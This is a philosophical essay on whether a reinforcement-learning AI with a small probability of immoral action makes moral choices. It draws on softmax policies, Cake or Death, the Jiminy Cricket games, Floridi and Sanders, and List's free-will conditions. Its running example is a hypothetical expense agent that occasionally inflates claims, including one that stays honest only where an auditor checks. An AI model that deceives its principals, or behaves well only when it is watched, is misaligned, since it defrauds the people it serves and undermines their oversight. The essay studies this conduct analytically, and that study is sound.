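# Whether an AI that rarely acts immorally is making moral choices

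## Stochastic policies and the four claims at issue

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers have long used it on game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it on the language models behind chatbots and software agents. Many systems trained this way give every available action a probability, with most of the probability on the better actions, and then draw one at random instead of always taking the best. Training can therefore make an immoral action very unlikely without ruling it out.

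A system that lies once in a thousand opportunities is obviously better than one that lies half the time. It is harder to say whether it chooses honesty on the other 999 occasions in anything like the way a person does. It is also unclear whether such a system is a moral agent, meaning a being that can act with reference to right and wrong. People disagree about these questions partly over ethics and partly over how the system works, so this section explains how it works first.

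### States, actions, rewards and policies

Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents the field as a framework for making sequential decisions under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. The framework relies mainly on four terms. A state is a situation in which the system has to act. An action is one of the things it can do there. The reward function is the score that training teaches the system to raise; *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as R(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. The policy is the rule, learned in training, that determines how the system acts in each state.

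Consider an agent that files expense claims for a company's staff. The state is all the information it has when it starts a claim: the receipts, the employee's notes, and the company's rules. Its two actions are reporting the sum honestly and inflating it. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for an honest claim and −10 for an inflated one, and that during training an auditor catches every inflated claim.

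A deterministic policy assigns one of the two actions to each state. A stochastic policy instead gives each action a probability π(a|s), the probability of action a given state s. If π(inflate|s) = 0.001, the agent inflates once in a thousand times on average in that state, and π(honest|s) must be 0.999 because the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities may differ in another state, such as one with a different pile of receipts.

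Training aims to maximize the expected total reward, which is an average. In the example, a policy that never inflates earns 1 per claim. A policy that inflates one claim in a thousand earns 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 10, or 0.989, per claim on average. Eliminating the remaining inflated claims would raise the average reward by only about 1%, even though the penalty is ten times the size of the reward.

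Nothing in the mathematics makes the reward function a moral one. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, note that one could train ethical agents by rewarding correct behaviour under a particular moral theory, but that people disagree widely about which theory to use. They mention utilitarianism, which might recommend a lie that saves a life, and rule-based theories, which might forbid it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss a toy problem from 2016 called Cake or Death, in which an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. It can ask a companion before acting. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The highest-scoring policy is to ask and then do whichever the companion says is ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik object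 that this policy is moral only incidentally, if at all, because it is chosen for its expected score.

### How training moves the probabilities

In many systems the probabilities come from scores. The system computes a score h(s, a) for each action, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = e^(h(s,a)/T) / Σ e^(h(s,b)/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every available action b. T is the temperature. Raising it makes the draw more random, and lowering it brings the draw closer to always taking the top-scored action. A Connect Four program in *Extending a Quantum Reinforcement Learning Exploration Policy with Flags to Connect Four* (2025) uses this rule, scoring each move by an estimate of future reward. The temperature falls during training so that the program tries many moves early on and increasingly favors high-scoring ones later.

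The formula's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 to every score leaves them unchanged. Because e raised to any finite power is greater than zero, every available action has a nonzero probability as long as T is above zero and the scores are finite.

Training adjusts the scores. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes REINFORCE, one of the earliest training methods, which makes actions that led to high reward more probable and actions that led to low reward less probable. It usually compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average reward so far, and changes the scores in proportion to the difference.

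A simple version with two actions shows why the probability of inflating shrinks without reaching zero. Let p be the current chance that the expense agent inflates. On average, one round of training widens the gap between the honest and dishonest scores in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference in reward. At the start, when p is 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When p has fallen to 0.001, p(1 − p) is roughly 0.001, so the average push towards honesty is about 250 times weaker. It weakens because an agent that hardly ever inflates is hardly ever penalized, and its honest claims now earn about the baseline reward. After a finite number of rounds the gap is still finite, so a small probability of inflating remains.

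A developer who wants an exact zero has to get it some other way. One way is to set the temperature to zero so that the agent always takes the top-scored action, which works only where that action is the honest one. Another is to add a shield, a component that removes forbidden actions from the options before the agent picks one.

### Language models as policies

A language model fits the scheme with little adjustment. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the next token as the action, the prompt and the text so far as the state, and the predicted distribution as the policy.

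Zhang and colleagues contrast two ways of training these models. In the older one, the model gives a single response to a prompt, receives a score for it, and the episode ends. In what they call agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts over many steps in an environment it sees only in part, and its actions include commands to outside tools as well as text. On their account, text alone leaves the outside world unchanged, while a tool command can fetch information or change something. If the expense agent writes in its working notes that a taxi cost 480 euros when the receipt is for 48, no money moves until it issues the command that submits the form.

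Training setups also differ in when they give reward. The agent in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) can answer in text or call a tool at each step, but its training objective counts only the final reward of each run. An expense agent trained this way would receive a score for the claim's outcome and no separate score for the reasoning that led to it.

"Inflating the claim" therefore covers many possible runs, rather than the single action of the two-action picture. A model can add a zero, invent a dinner or round up every fare, and it can do each of these through many different strings of tokens. The probability of any one complete run is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each response. The probability of inflating is the sum of those products over every run that ends in an inflated claim.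 Nobody can write out this sum for a real model, so evaluators run the model many times and count how often it inflates. The fraction of runs that end in an inflated claim is an estimate of the wrong-action rate, which is the share of choices of a given kind in which the system takes the immoral action.

Reducing those runs to two actions, honest and inflated, loses a good deal of realism, but it keeps the feature that the philosophical dispute depends on, a wrong action with a small but nonzero probability.

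### The expense agent in numbers

Call the difference between the honest score and the dishonest one Δ. With only two actions, the softmax reduces to a short formula for the chance of inflating:

π(inflate|s) = 1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

If Δ is zero, the agent inflates half the time at any temperature. As Δ grows, the chance falls roughly exponentially. With Δ = 6.9 and a temperature of 1, e^6.9 is about 992, so the agent inflates about one claim in 993, or 0.1%. The same scores give very different rates at other temperatures.

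| Temperature | Chance of inflating one claim | Expected inflated claims in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 0.001 | about 0.1% |
| 1 | about 0.1% | 1 | about 63% |
| 2 | about 3% | 31 | practically 100% |

The rate in the bottom row is about 30,000 times as high as in the top row, although nothing the agent learned has changed. An operator can make this change after training by adjusting one setting, which bears on whether the draw should be called a choice.

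The last column treats the claims as independent of one another. If each claim has a 0.999 chance of being honest, the chance that all 1,000 are honest is (0.999)^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one inflated claim is therefore 1 − (0.999)^1000, or about 63%. That chance reaches 50% after about 700 claims and is over 99% after 5,000. So a busy agent that almost never inflates a claim will probably still inflate at least one in an ordinary month.

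Real agents can violate the independence assumption. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model agent's policy as a mapping from its whole history to a probability distribution over actions. An agent that can still see last week's inflated claim is therefore in a different state from one that cannot, and it may be more likely to inflate again. Inflated claims would then cluster, so at the same average rate, more batches would contain none and some would contain many.

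The average also doesn't show which claims are inflated. One agent might inflate any claim with probability 0.1%. Another might follow a deterministic policy and inflate only claims with a particular combination of receipts, which appears in, say, one claim in a thousand. If such claims arrive at random, both agents have a wrong-action rate of 0.1% and a 63% chance of inflating at least one claim in 1,000. An investigator couldn't distinguish the agents by counting outcomes and would have to submit the same claim repeatedly. The first agent would nearly always file it honestly, while the second would either inflate it every time or never. Reliability here means only a low wrong-action rate, whatever the cause, so both agents are reliable.

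### Four claims

Suppose the expense agent has now filed 1,000 claims, 999 of them honest. Someone who calls it an ethical agent because of this record could mean any of four things.

The least demanding claim is that the agent's actions are right. Knoks and Slavkovik treat right and wrong as properties of actions and point out that, unlike good and bad, they don't come in degrees. On their analysis, an action is morally right insofar as it belongs to the policy that scores highest on a moral reward function. If that function rewards honesty, the 999 honest filings are right and the remaining one is wrong. The agent's policy as a whole is then far better than one that inflates 3% of claims, but it still falls short of the right policy.

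To say that the agent chooses is to say, roughly, that it had more than one option and that something about the agent settled which one it took. A stone that rolls down one side of a hill could have rolled down the other, but nobody thinks it chose. One point in dispute is whether drawing an action from a learned distribution is more like choosing or more like the stone's rolling.

Moral agency is a capacity, which a being can have even while asleep, and accounts differ on what it requires. Knoks and Slavkovik start from a definition by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, for whom a moral agent is one capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. The expense agent meets this definition, and would still meet it if it inflated half its claims. Knoks and Slavkovik regard the definition as a stipulation, which is convenient because even very crude machines help and harm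 people, and designers have reason to care about that. Anyone who wants the term to pick out something that adults have and machines perhaps lack will need a stricter definition.

The last category is moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action. Knoks and Slavkovik mention it but largely set it aside as less relevant to engineering. It may matter most to a company that has just paid out on a false claim and wants to know whom to hold to account.

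Familiar cases show that some of these claims can be true when others are false. A guide dog stops at the kerb because a car is coming, although its handler has told it to go forward. The dog does the right thing, and there is a fair case that it chooses between obeying and refusing. Few people would infer that it is a moral agent. If it led its handler into the road instead, the trainers would take it back for more training, and nobody would think it had morally wronged him.

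A three-year-old takes her brother's biscuit and hides behind the sofa to eat it. She acted wrongly, and she chose to. Her hiding suggests she has some idea that this was not allowed, though she may only understand what happens when her father finds out. Her parents will scold her, partly to teach her the understanding that full blame would require. Some accounts would count her as a moral agent already and others as still becoming one, but either way she bears little responsibility.

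An adult who pads her expenses, knowing that it is dishonest, acts wrongly, chooses to do so, is a moral agent, and is responsible for what she does. But a moral agent is not always responsible for the wrong sum on her claim. If a colleague slips her a forged receipt and she files the claim in good faith, she is still a moral agent, but she is not to blame.

An agent can also do the right thing without doing it for the right reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik imagine someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is the right action, but the donor's reason has nothing to do with the people dying for want of a doctor. Philosophers use the term moral worth for the credit an agent earns by doing the right thing for the right reasons, and this donor earns none. An adult who files honest claims only because she fears an audit is in much the same position.

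A wrong-action rate bears directly only on the claim about right action. A well-trained dog might make a mistake at one in a thousand road crossings, while a fully responsible adult might pad one expense claim in thirty. Inferring choice, agency or responsibility from a low rate requires a further premise, and the main positions differ on which premise, if any, is adequate.

The first position is that a system acts ethically if it reliably does the right thing, whatever goes on inside it. The second holds that the system must also choose between options, and that it does so if it has several actions open to it and selects one based on its goals. A third, stricter position requires reasons-responsiveness, which means that the system recognises moral reasons, such as the fact that a filing would deceive the employer, and acts on them across a range of situations, including ones that did not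 occur. The fourth is that no such system is a moral agent, whatever its rate of wrong actions, because it lacks something that this kind of training does not supply.

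## The view that good conduct is enough

People usually judge one another by conduct, because they have little else to go on. An employer who has received 999 honest claims from a clerk will call him honest without knowing what he was thinking when he filed them. If the expense agent has filed as many honest claims, the simplest position is to call it honest too. An inflated taxi fare also costs the company the same amount whether a clerk or a program submitted it, and the company mostly cares about the money.

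### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders gave an influential defence of this position in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They argue for "mind-less morality", the view that a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility.

Their argument depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer considers. An accountant might describe the expense agent by the claims it files, and an engineer by the numbers inside the model. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state, as when a receipt arrives and the expense agent opens a claim. An autonomous system can also change its state without a stimulus, for instance by rechecking a total. An adaptive system can change the rules by which it moves from one state to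 another, as happens when training makes honest filings more likely. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

Whether a machine counts as adaptive depends on the level at which it is observed. Around 1960, the computer scientist Donald Michie built Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine, out of matchboxes. It had about 300 boxes, one for each position it could face, and the coloured beads in each box stood for the possible moves. The operator picked each move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removed the beads that had led to it, and after a win added more beads of the colours drawn, so losing moves became rarer and eventually impossible. Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that responds to its opponent but doesn't learn. Over a tournament it improves, so at that level it is adaptive. Someone who can see into the boxes finds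 the operator following the same written rule throughout, with only the bead counts changing, so at that level it is not adaptive.

The expense agent is in a similar position. It adapts during training. If the company then freezes the policy, an observer who sees only the later filings may find no adaptation, unless the agent keeps notes that change how it handles new claims.

It seems odd that a system could stop being an agent because somebody looked at how it works inside. Floridi and Sanders accept that agenthood always depends on a level of abstraction, and a particular level can be defended by its purpose. A company deciding whether to let the agent file claims has good reason to look at filings. But others can choose different levels for their own purposes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, uses the same levels to show differences between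 computers and human moral agents. It also raises the question of whether a program that changes its own code could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The method makes such disagreements more precise, but I don't think it settles which features matter morally.

Being a moral agent is different from being a good one. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold set on the observed features, and morally evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold is that no claim is inflated. An agent that inflates one claim in a thousand has a 63% chance of becoming evil within its first 1,000 claims, even though its policy never changes. The company could instead set the threshold on the monthly share of inflated claims and tolerate up to 1%, much as people tolerate a spam filter that occasionally loses a message. The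 same agent would then be good in almost every month. People have to choose the tolerance, and they can't tell from the agent's record which choice is correct.

Separating agency from responsibility has a practical advantage. A company that finds its agent inflating claims can retrain it, disconnect it from the payment system or delete it without first deciding whether it deserves blame. The drawback, which Floridi and Sanders acknowledge, is that many more things would count as moral agents, including organizations and animals such as the guide dog at the kerb.

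### Ethics as a reinforcement-learning problem

If good conduct is enough, the engineering task is to produce it. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, describes reinforcement learning as an intuitive approach because it trains systems to make decisions. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman made an early case for it in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016). They objected that older rule-based systems needed programmers to supply the ethical rules in advance and couldn't make decisions while still uncertain about what was ethical.

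Their alternative is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state and must infer the rest from evidence. They put the correct ethical standard in the hidden part of the state, as a function that scores actions. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate standard, updates those probabilities as it learns, and follows the policy with the highest expected score.

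Their first example is Cake or Death, the toy problem from the previous section, which comes from work by Stuart Armstrong and is named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. It has three states: one in which baking is ethical, one in which killing is ethical, and an end state. The agent gives each of the first two a probability of 50%. Asking the companion carries no penalty and always gets the correct answer, and doing the unethical thing earns 0.

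| Policy | Reward if baking is ethical | Reward if killing is ethical | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking first does best because it lets the agent collect whichever reward is available. If q is the probability that killing is ethical, asking earns 1 + 2q on average, killing earns 3q and baking earns 1 − q, so asking is never worse than either, whatever the agent's starting belief.

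The second row is more worrying. Killing people wrongly carries no penalty, so an agent that couldn't ask would kill whenever q was above a quarter. At even odds, an agent that could ask would still kill without asking if the question reduced its reward by more than 0.5. A penalty of more than 2 for wrongful killing would make baking the better choice at those odds for an agent that couldn't ask. The agent's apparent caution therefore depends on how much reward it loses by asking and on a penalty that the designers left out.

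A learning agent may avoid asking a question even when asking carries no penalty. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier forum post, describes a badly designed agent that judges its future actions by its present, undecided values. It values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. If it asks which is right, it expects an equal chance of doing either, which is worth 1 on average by those values. Killing without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the correct standard as a fixed fact that the agent has yet to discover. The companion's answer then changes the agent's beliefs but not its objective.

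In their second example, Burning Room, a person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot can take a short route through the fire, take a longer and safer one, or accept a penalty of 0.5 to ask whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask. With the values they give, and ignoring any discount for delay, asking is best only if the robot is already between about 63% and 97% confident that the object matters more. At 50%, taking the long route without asking is slightly better.

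### Penalizing immoral actions in text games

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tried to improve conduct in richer settings. They used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, including the Zork series, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Over six months, annotators went through more than 400,000 lines of source code, marked morally significant events and rated their severity from 1 to 3. The main measure, Immorality, is the total severity of an agent's harmful actions toward others in one run. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so the games' own scoring was a poor guide to moral conduct.

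The baseline agent used a small language model, GPT-2, to suggest commands, and a trained network to score them by expected game reward. Hendrycks and colleagues added another language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, to rate how immoral each command was. If the rating passed a fixed limit, they subtracted 10 from the command's score. Under a softmax at temperature 1, this cuts the command's odds of being chosen by a factor of about 22,000.

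This lowered average Immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of the available game score that agents earned barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. (The paper's text gives a 64% reduction, which doesn't match its tables.) Much of the remaining harm came from the moral model's mistakes. When the researchers replaced its ratings with the annotators' labels, Immorality fell to 0.13. When they used those labels to subtract 0.5 from the reward during training instead of changing the action scores, Immorality was 1.26.

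The results also show that a count of wrong actions can mislead, because an agent may do little wrong only because it is too incompetent to get far. An agent with untrained action scores had an Immorality of 2.75, lower than the trained baseline, largely because it made almost no progress. The expert walkthroughs scored 14.12, but they completed the games, which can require some harmful acts. Per percentage point of progress, the order reverses, with the untrained agent at 3.12, the agent with the moral penalty at 0.52 and the experts at 0.14.

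Researchers have largely moved on from tests of this kind. They now place language-model agents with access to tools in simulated workplaces and computer systems to see whether the agents deceive people or break rules.

### When good conduct is incidental

Knoks and Slavkovik, writing in August 2026, ask what justifies an engineer in calling a trained system's behaviour moral. Textbooks often describe a reinforcement-learning agent as maximizing its own reward, and they take that description literally, as a standard of self-interest. Morality is a separate standard, and the same action can be right by one and wrong by the other. On their view, a policy that maximizes reward is moral only if the reward expresses a moral standard. Otherwise, even if the policy regularly produces good conduct, it does so by coincidence.

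They then work out which moral terms apply to which parts of a learning system. They distinguish right and wrong from good and bad, and both pairs from fittingness, which concerns whether a response gets things right. They also distinguish these from reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action.

| Part of the system | Right or wrong | Good or bad | Fitting or unfitting | A reason for or against |
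|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action in a given state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward signal | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An action can be bad on its own and still be part of the best policy. For example, the expense agent might lose a little reward by stopping to request a missing receipt but earn more later because the claim is accurate. Rewards come in degrees, so they can't themselves be right or wrong. They can measure how good something is or serve as reasons, as when a reward of −10 for inflating a claim counts against inflating it.

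Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that a number is a satisfactory reason. People usually have several reasons for and against an action, and these differ in kind. A single −10 combines the lie, the company's loss and the broken rule. Knoks and Slavkovik see more promise in work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give each value its own reward function and rank the values. But the ranking is fixed, whereas the importance of a moral consideration varies with the situation. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise might outweigh someone's welfare.

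By this analysis, Cake or Death does fairly well in one respect, because its ethical scoring function gives words like "right" something to refer to, even though the function implies that killing three people is sometimes the best thing to do. A Pac-Man agent built by Noothigattu and colleagues does worse. It switches between a policy trained to win points and another trained on demonstrations in which Pac-Man avoids eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the second policy's rewards mix game points with intended moral penalties, which leaves no separate standard for calling the policy moral. The Jiminy Cricket agents seem open to a similar objection, because their final action scores combine expected game reward with a moral penalty.

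Changing the expense example shows why this could matter in practice. One developer penalizes every inflated claim, and another penalizes only those that an auditor catches. While the auditor catches every inflated claim, both agents receive the same rewards and can learn the same policy. If the auditor then stops checking claims under 50 euros and training continues, the first agent still loses reward for inflating them. The second doesn't, so if inflated claims earn at least as much reward as honest ones, its reward gives it no incentive to stay honest on those claims.

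### Replies from the behavioural side

Someone who judges by conduct can answer that this difference is one of conduct. Evaluators can submit small, unaudited claims and see which agent inflates them. If the two agents behave alike in every situation anyone can devise, the employer has no practical use for knowing that one is honest only incidentally. This is a good answer, but it requires much stronger evidence than a low wrong-action rate on audited claims, because the tests have to include cases where dishonesty would be rewarded more than honesty.

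Another reply is that nobody can check a machine's inner states, so a test of moral agency shouldn't depend on them. Asking the machine for its motives doesn't help much. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that people readily accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but would be less ready to accept it from an artificial agent. Human motives are hard to verify too, yet people still hold each other to moral standards.

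This reply is stronger against critics who require consciousness or sincere concern than against Knoks and Slavkovik, whose condition concerns the reward function, which the developers wrote or trained and can examine. Researchers can also inspect a model's internal computations, though they often struggle to interpret them, so a machine's inner workings are not entirely beyond checking. The company could reasonably let the expense agent file claims based on broad testing alone, but the agent's filing record doesn't show whether it chose to file them honestly.

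## The view that choosing between options is enough

People who call a clerk honest usually assume that he could have padded his claims and chose not to. Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) that an AI system could also make such choices. In his view, it has free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls what it does.

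List means something fairly modest by free will. A judge who asks whether someone signed a contract freely wants to know whether the signer was drunk, sleepwalking or acting under a compulsion, not whether he could have broken the laws of nature or had formed his own character from birth. List thinks this everyday notion is the useful one, and that it doesn't exclude machines in advance.

List's method comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a thing by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that people can usefully and extensively predict in this way. List also allows a more realist reading, in which a good explanation of this kind is only evidence that the system has the relevant capacities, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive.

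### The three conditions

List requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. An intentional agent pursues goals based on its beliefs and desires. List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. The expense agent plausibly has something like both, since it tracks what is on the receipt and works to get a claim accepted.

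Sceptics object that a language model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next and may only be reproducing statistical patterns in text. In reply, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that training for prediction could produce beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate picture of the world helps a system predict text. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* also takes seriously the idea that language models are minimal agents with beliefs and desires, because people often ascribe beliefs based on a stable pattern of behaviour. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, people say she believes that eating meat is wrong, whatever she is thinking at the time. There would be less reason to ascribe beliefs about a fare to an expense agent that took it to be 48 euros in one sentence and 480 in the next.

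List argues that when we explain an action by an agent's beliefs and goals, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them in light of its goals, and chose one on that basis. The evaluation can be slow and deliberate or fast and instinctive. Political scientists use this kind of explanation for votes, and economists use it for purchases. In *Decision theory presupposes free will* (2024), List argues that the mathematical theory of choice also makes little sense unless the people it describes really can choose between alternatives.

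Causal control requires the agent's own beliefs, goals or intentions to make the difference to what it does. List says a mental state makes the difference to an action if two counterfactuals are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state, in other similar circumstances, the agent would also perform the action.

His example is raising his arm to vote yes in a committee. He would not have raised it without intending to vote yes, and with that intention, he would still have raised it if the meeting had been slightly different.

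An evaluator could try both tests on the expense agent, treating its goal of reporting the true fare as the relevant state. In the first test, she replaces that goal with another, such as getting the employee as much money as possible. If the agent still files 48 euros, perhaps because the form copies the figure from a scanned receipt, its goal made no difference. In the second, she keeps the goal and varies the taxi firm, the currency and the employee. If the agent reports the true fare every time, its goal explains the filings far better than a list of the numbers inside the model. The goal is also a better place to intervene. Telling the agent that the company now reimburses only half of each fare should change its filings predictably, whereas changing one of its parameters probably won't.

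The tests can imply that the agent controls its honest filings but not the one claim in a thousand that it inflates, which is an odd result. This happens if the agent had its usual beliefs and goals on that occasion and only the random draw was different. Those beliefs and goals led to honest filings in 999 similar cases, so they can't have made the difference. The result might change if an unusual draw led the agent to write a plan to inflate the claim and it then followed the plan, because the plan itself could pass both tests.

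### Open options in a deterministic machine

Computers are normally deterministic, meaning that each state of the machine fixes the next. Even a "random" draw usually comes from a formula that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a sequence that looks random. In principle, an engineer who restores the same model, text and seed will get the same expense claim again. So at any given moment, the expense agent seems able to do only one thing.

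List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers said that free will is compatible with determinism. Some of them think that a free agent doesn't need alternatives, but List thinks it does, so he has to explain how a deterministic machine can have them.

He explains this using levels of description, as Floridi and Sanders do. One can describe the machine at the micro-level, by every binary operation it performs, or at the macro-level, by its beliefs, goals and options. Many different micro-states amount to the same macro-state. For example, the agent can believe that the fare was 48 euros and aim to follow the company's rules whatever its seed is.

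What is possible depends on which facts one holds fixed. Write F(x) for the action that follows from micro-state x. If one holds x fixed, F(x) is the only possible action. If one holds only the macro-state M fixed, the possible actions are all those that follow from some micro-state that amounts to M:

Possible(M) = {F(x) : x amounts to M}

Suppose the agent's beliefs and goals stay the same across 1,000 possible seeds, of which 999 lead to an honest claim and one to an inflated claim. Each seed leads to exactly one action, but the agent's beliefs and goals don't determine which, so both actions remain possible at the macro-level. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another, and that the level of agency is the one that matters for free will. Wright (2022) criticizes List's theory in *Compatibilist Libertarianism* but accepts that this model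 is coherent.

The same reasoning applies to a roulette wheel, which can land on red or black when described at the level a casino uses, yet nobody thinks the wheel chooses. So having more than one possible outcome at the macro-level isn't sufficient for choice. *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2011) adds that an agent must intentionally endorse a free choice, which rules out merely picking at random.

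Inflating a claim counts as an option for the expense agent because of its place in the explanation of what the agent does. If someone asks why the agent filed 48 euros rather than 480, a good answer might be that it had both figures available, that 480 would have misstated the fare, and that it was aiming for an accurate claim. This answer treats inflating as something the agent could have done and rejected, and it would be just as good if the chance of inflating were one in a million.

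A low probability of acting immorally therefore doesn't determine whether an AI has a choice. In The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List points out that a person's options needn't be equally likely, since the person may find one much more attractive than the rest. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends can predict the order, but he still chooses it. Similarly, if an operator raises the expense agent's temperature, the agent inflates claims more often but gains no new option.

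By contrast, if a shield removes the inflated claim from the agent's options, that removal explains why the agent claims 48 rather than 480. The agent may still choose how to word the claim, but its goals no longer explain why the sum is accurate.

A harder case between these two is an agent with no shield whose beliefs and goals would lead to an honest claim from every micro-state that could realize them. Under the formula above, this agent has only one possible action, although the explanation of its honesty still includes two. List would probably say that it could inflate its claim but won't, as he says of Martin Luther's "I can do no other". That answer relies on the explanation alone, because the levels model no longer has a second path.

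### From chess programs to Minecraft

If describing something as a chooser were enough for free will, thermostats and chess programs would have it. A thermostat can be described as believing that the room is cold and choosing to turn on the heating. A chess program can be described as considering every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score. List denies that either has free will, because one can explain both at least as well without mentioning choice. The chess program, for example, can be explained as just a rule that takes each position to the next.

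This excludes the simplest version of the expense agent. It has only two actions, and the softmax formula already gives its chance of inflating an expense, so describing it as choosing doesn't improve the prediction. A language model that reads receipts, writes notes and operates the payment system is a better candidate. People can often predict its filings by asking what it is trying to do, which nobody can do by working through billions of multiplications.

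On this criterion, a system could apparently lose its free will when researchers find a better explanation of its internal workings. List can reply that the same is true of people, whose behaviour neuroscientists might one day explain in far more detail. He can also reply that the quality of an explanation is only evidence of a capacity. Better evidence would then show that the system never had free will, which is less strange than its losing free will by being studied.

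Another objection is that most AI systems act only when someone prompts them. The expense agent does nothing until a receipt arrives. List compares such systems to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. His argument requires only that they have free will while they are choosing.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, has applied the three conditions to particular systems. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that his 2025 study considered an agent called Voyager and fictional killer drones called "Spitenik", which have the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

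Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft, an open-ended game of exploration and building. *Voyager* (2023) explains that the agent repeatedly prompts a language model, adding to each prompt what happened in the game, any errors from running its last program, and a check on whether it completed the task. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023) gives its long-term goal as "discovering as many diverse things as possible". List's conditions seem to fit Voyager because it has a standing goal, it can attempt many different things at any moment, and what it attempts depends on that goal and on how its earlier attempts went.

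Martela concludes that both systems meet all three conditions, and that people have to assume that the latest AI agents have free will in order to understand and predict them. The drones add little support for this because they are hypothetical and their behaviour is stipulated. Voyager is a real system, but its developers also describe it as a loop of prompts, programs and error messages. To show that Voyager passes List's test, someone would need to find that explaining its behaviour in terms of goals predicts it better than explaining it in terms of that loop.

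Martela thinks developers are still responsible for what an AI does, even if it has free will. He told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that when a dog attacks a child, people blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible for training it or keeping it out of situations where it could do harm. Likewise, people can blame a drone while its developer keeps the main responsibility. This comparison considerably weakens the case that the drone makes moral choices, because blaming a dog mostly means correcting it.

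### Whether these are the right options

Wright doubts that List's options are the ones people care about when they hold each other responsible. The social sciences may need to assume that people have alternatives, but they use the assumption to explain behaviour, not to judge whether blame is fair. Wright compares this with an anthropologist who successfully explains an ancient ritual by the beliefs of those who performed it, without justifying the ritual. In the same way, a theory could explain why people blame a clerk who "could have done otherwise" even if blaming him were never justified.

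In correspondence with Wright, List replied that responsibility belongs to the level of agency, so its requirements should be assessed there and not in particle physics. Wright agrees that people discuss responsibility in terms of agents and intentions, but he objects that their ordinary idea of being able to do otherwise may still include a condition about the physical world, and that List hasn't shown that it doesn't.

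Wright then argues that it does include one. Suppose you live in London and say on Friday night that you could visit a friend in Manchester the next day. On List's account this is true, even though you end up staying at home. If physics is deterministic, the atoms in your body were always going to be in London on Saturday. You can't go to Manchester without your body, so Wright concludes that you couldn't have gone.

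The disputed step goes from atoms to bodies, which crosses List's levels. Wright supports it with an imaginary machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surface around the slit. Over many firings both lights come on, so at the macro-level either is possible. But suppose a detector measures one atom after its release and shows that it will go through. Wright finds it very hard to maintain that the green light could still come on this time.

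This argument is easier to apply to software than to people. Wright admits that nobody normally has the relevant information about someone's atoms, but an engineer could record an expense agent's seed and rerun the model to find out what it will file. Once she knows that this run will end in an honest claim, it sounds odd to say the agent could inflate it.

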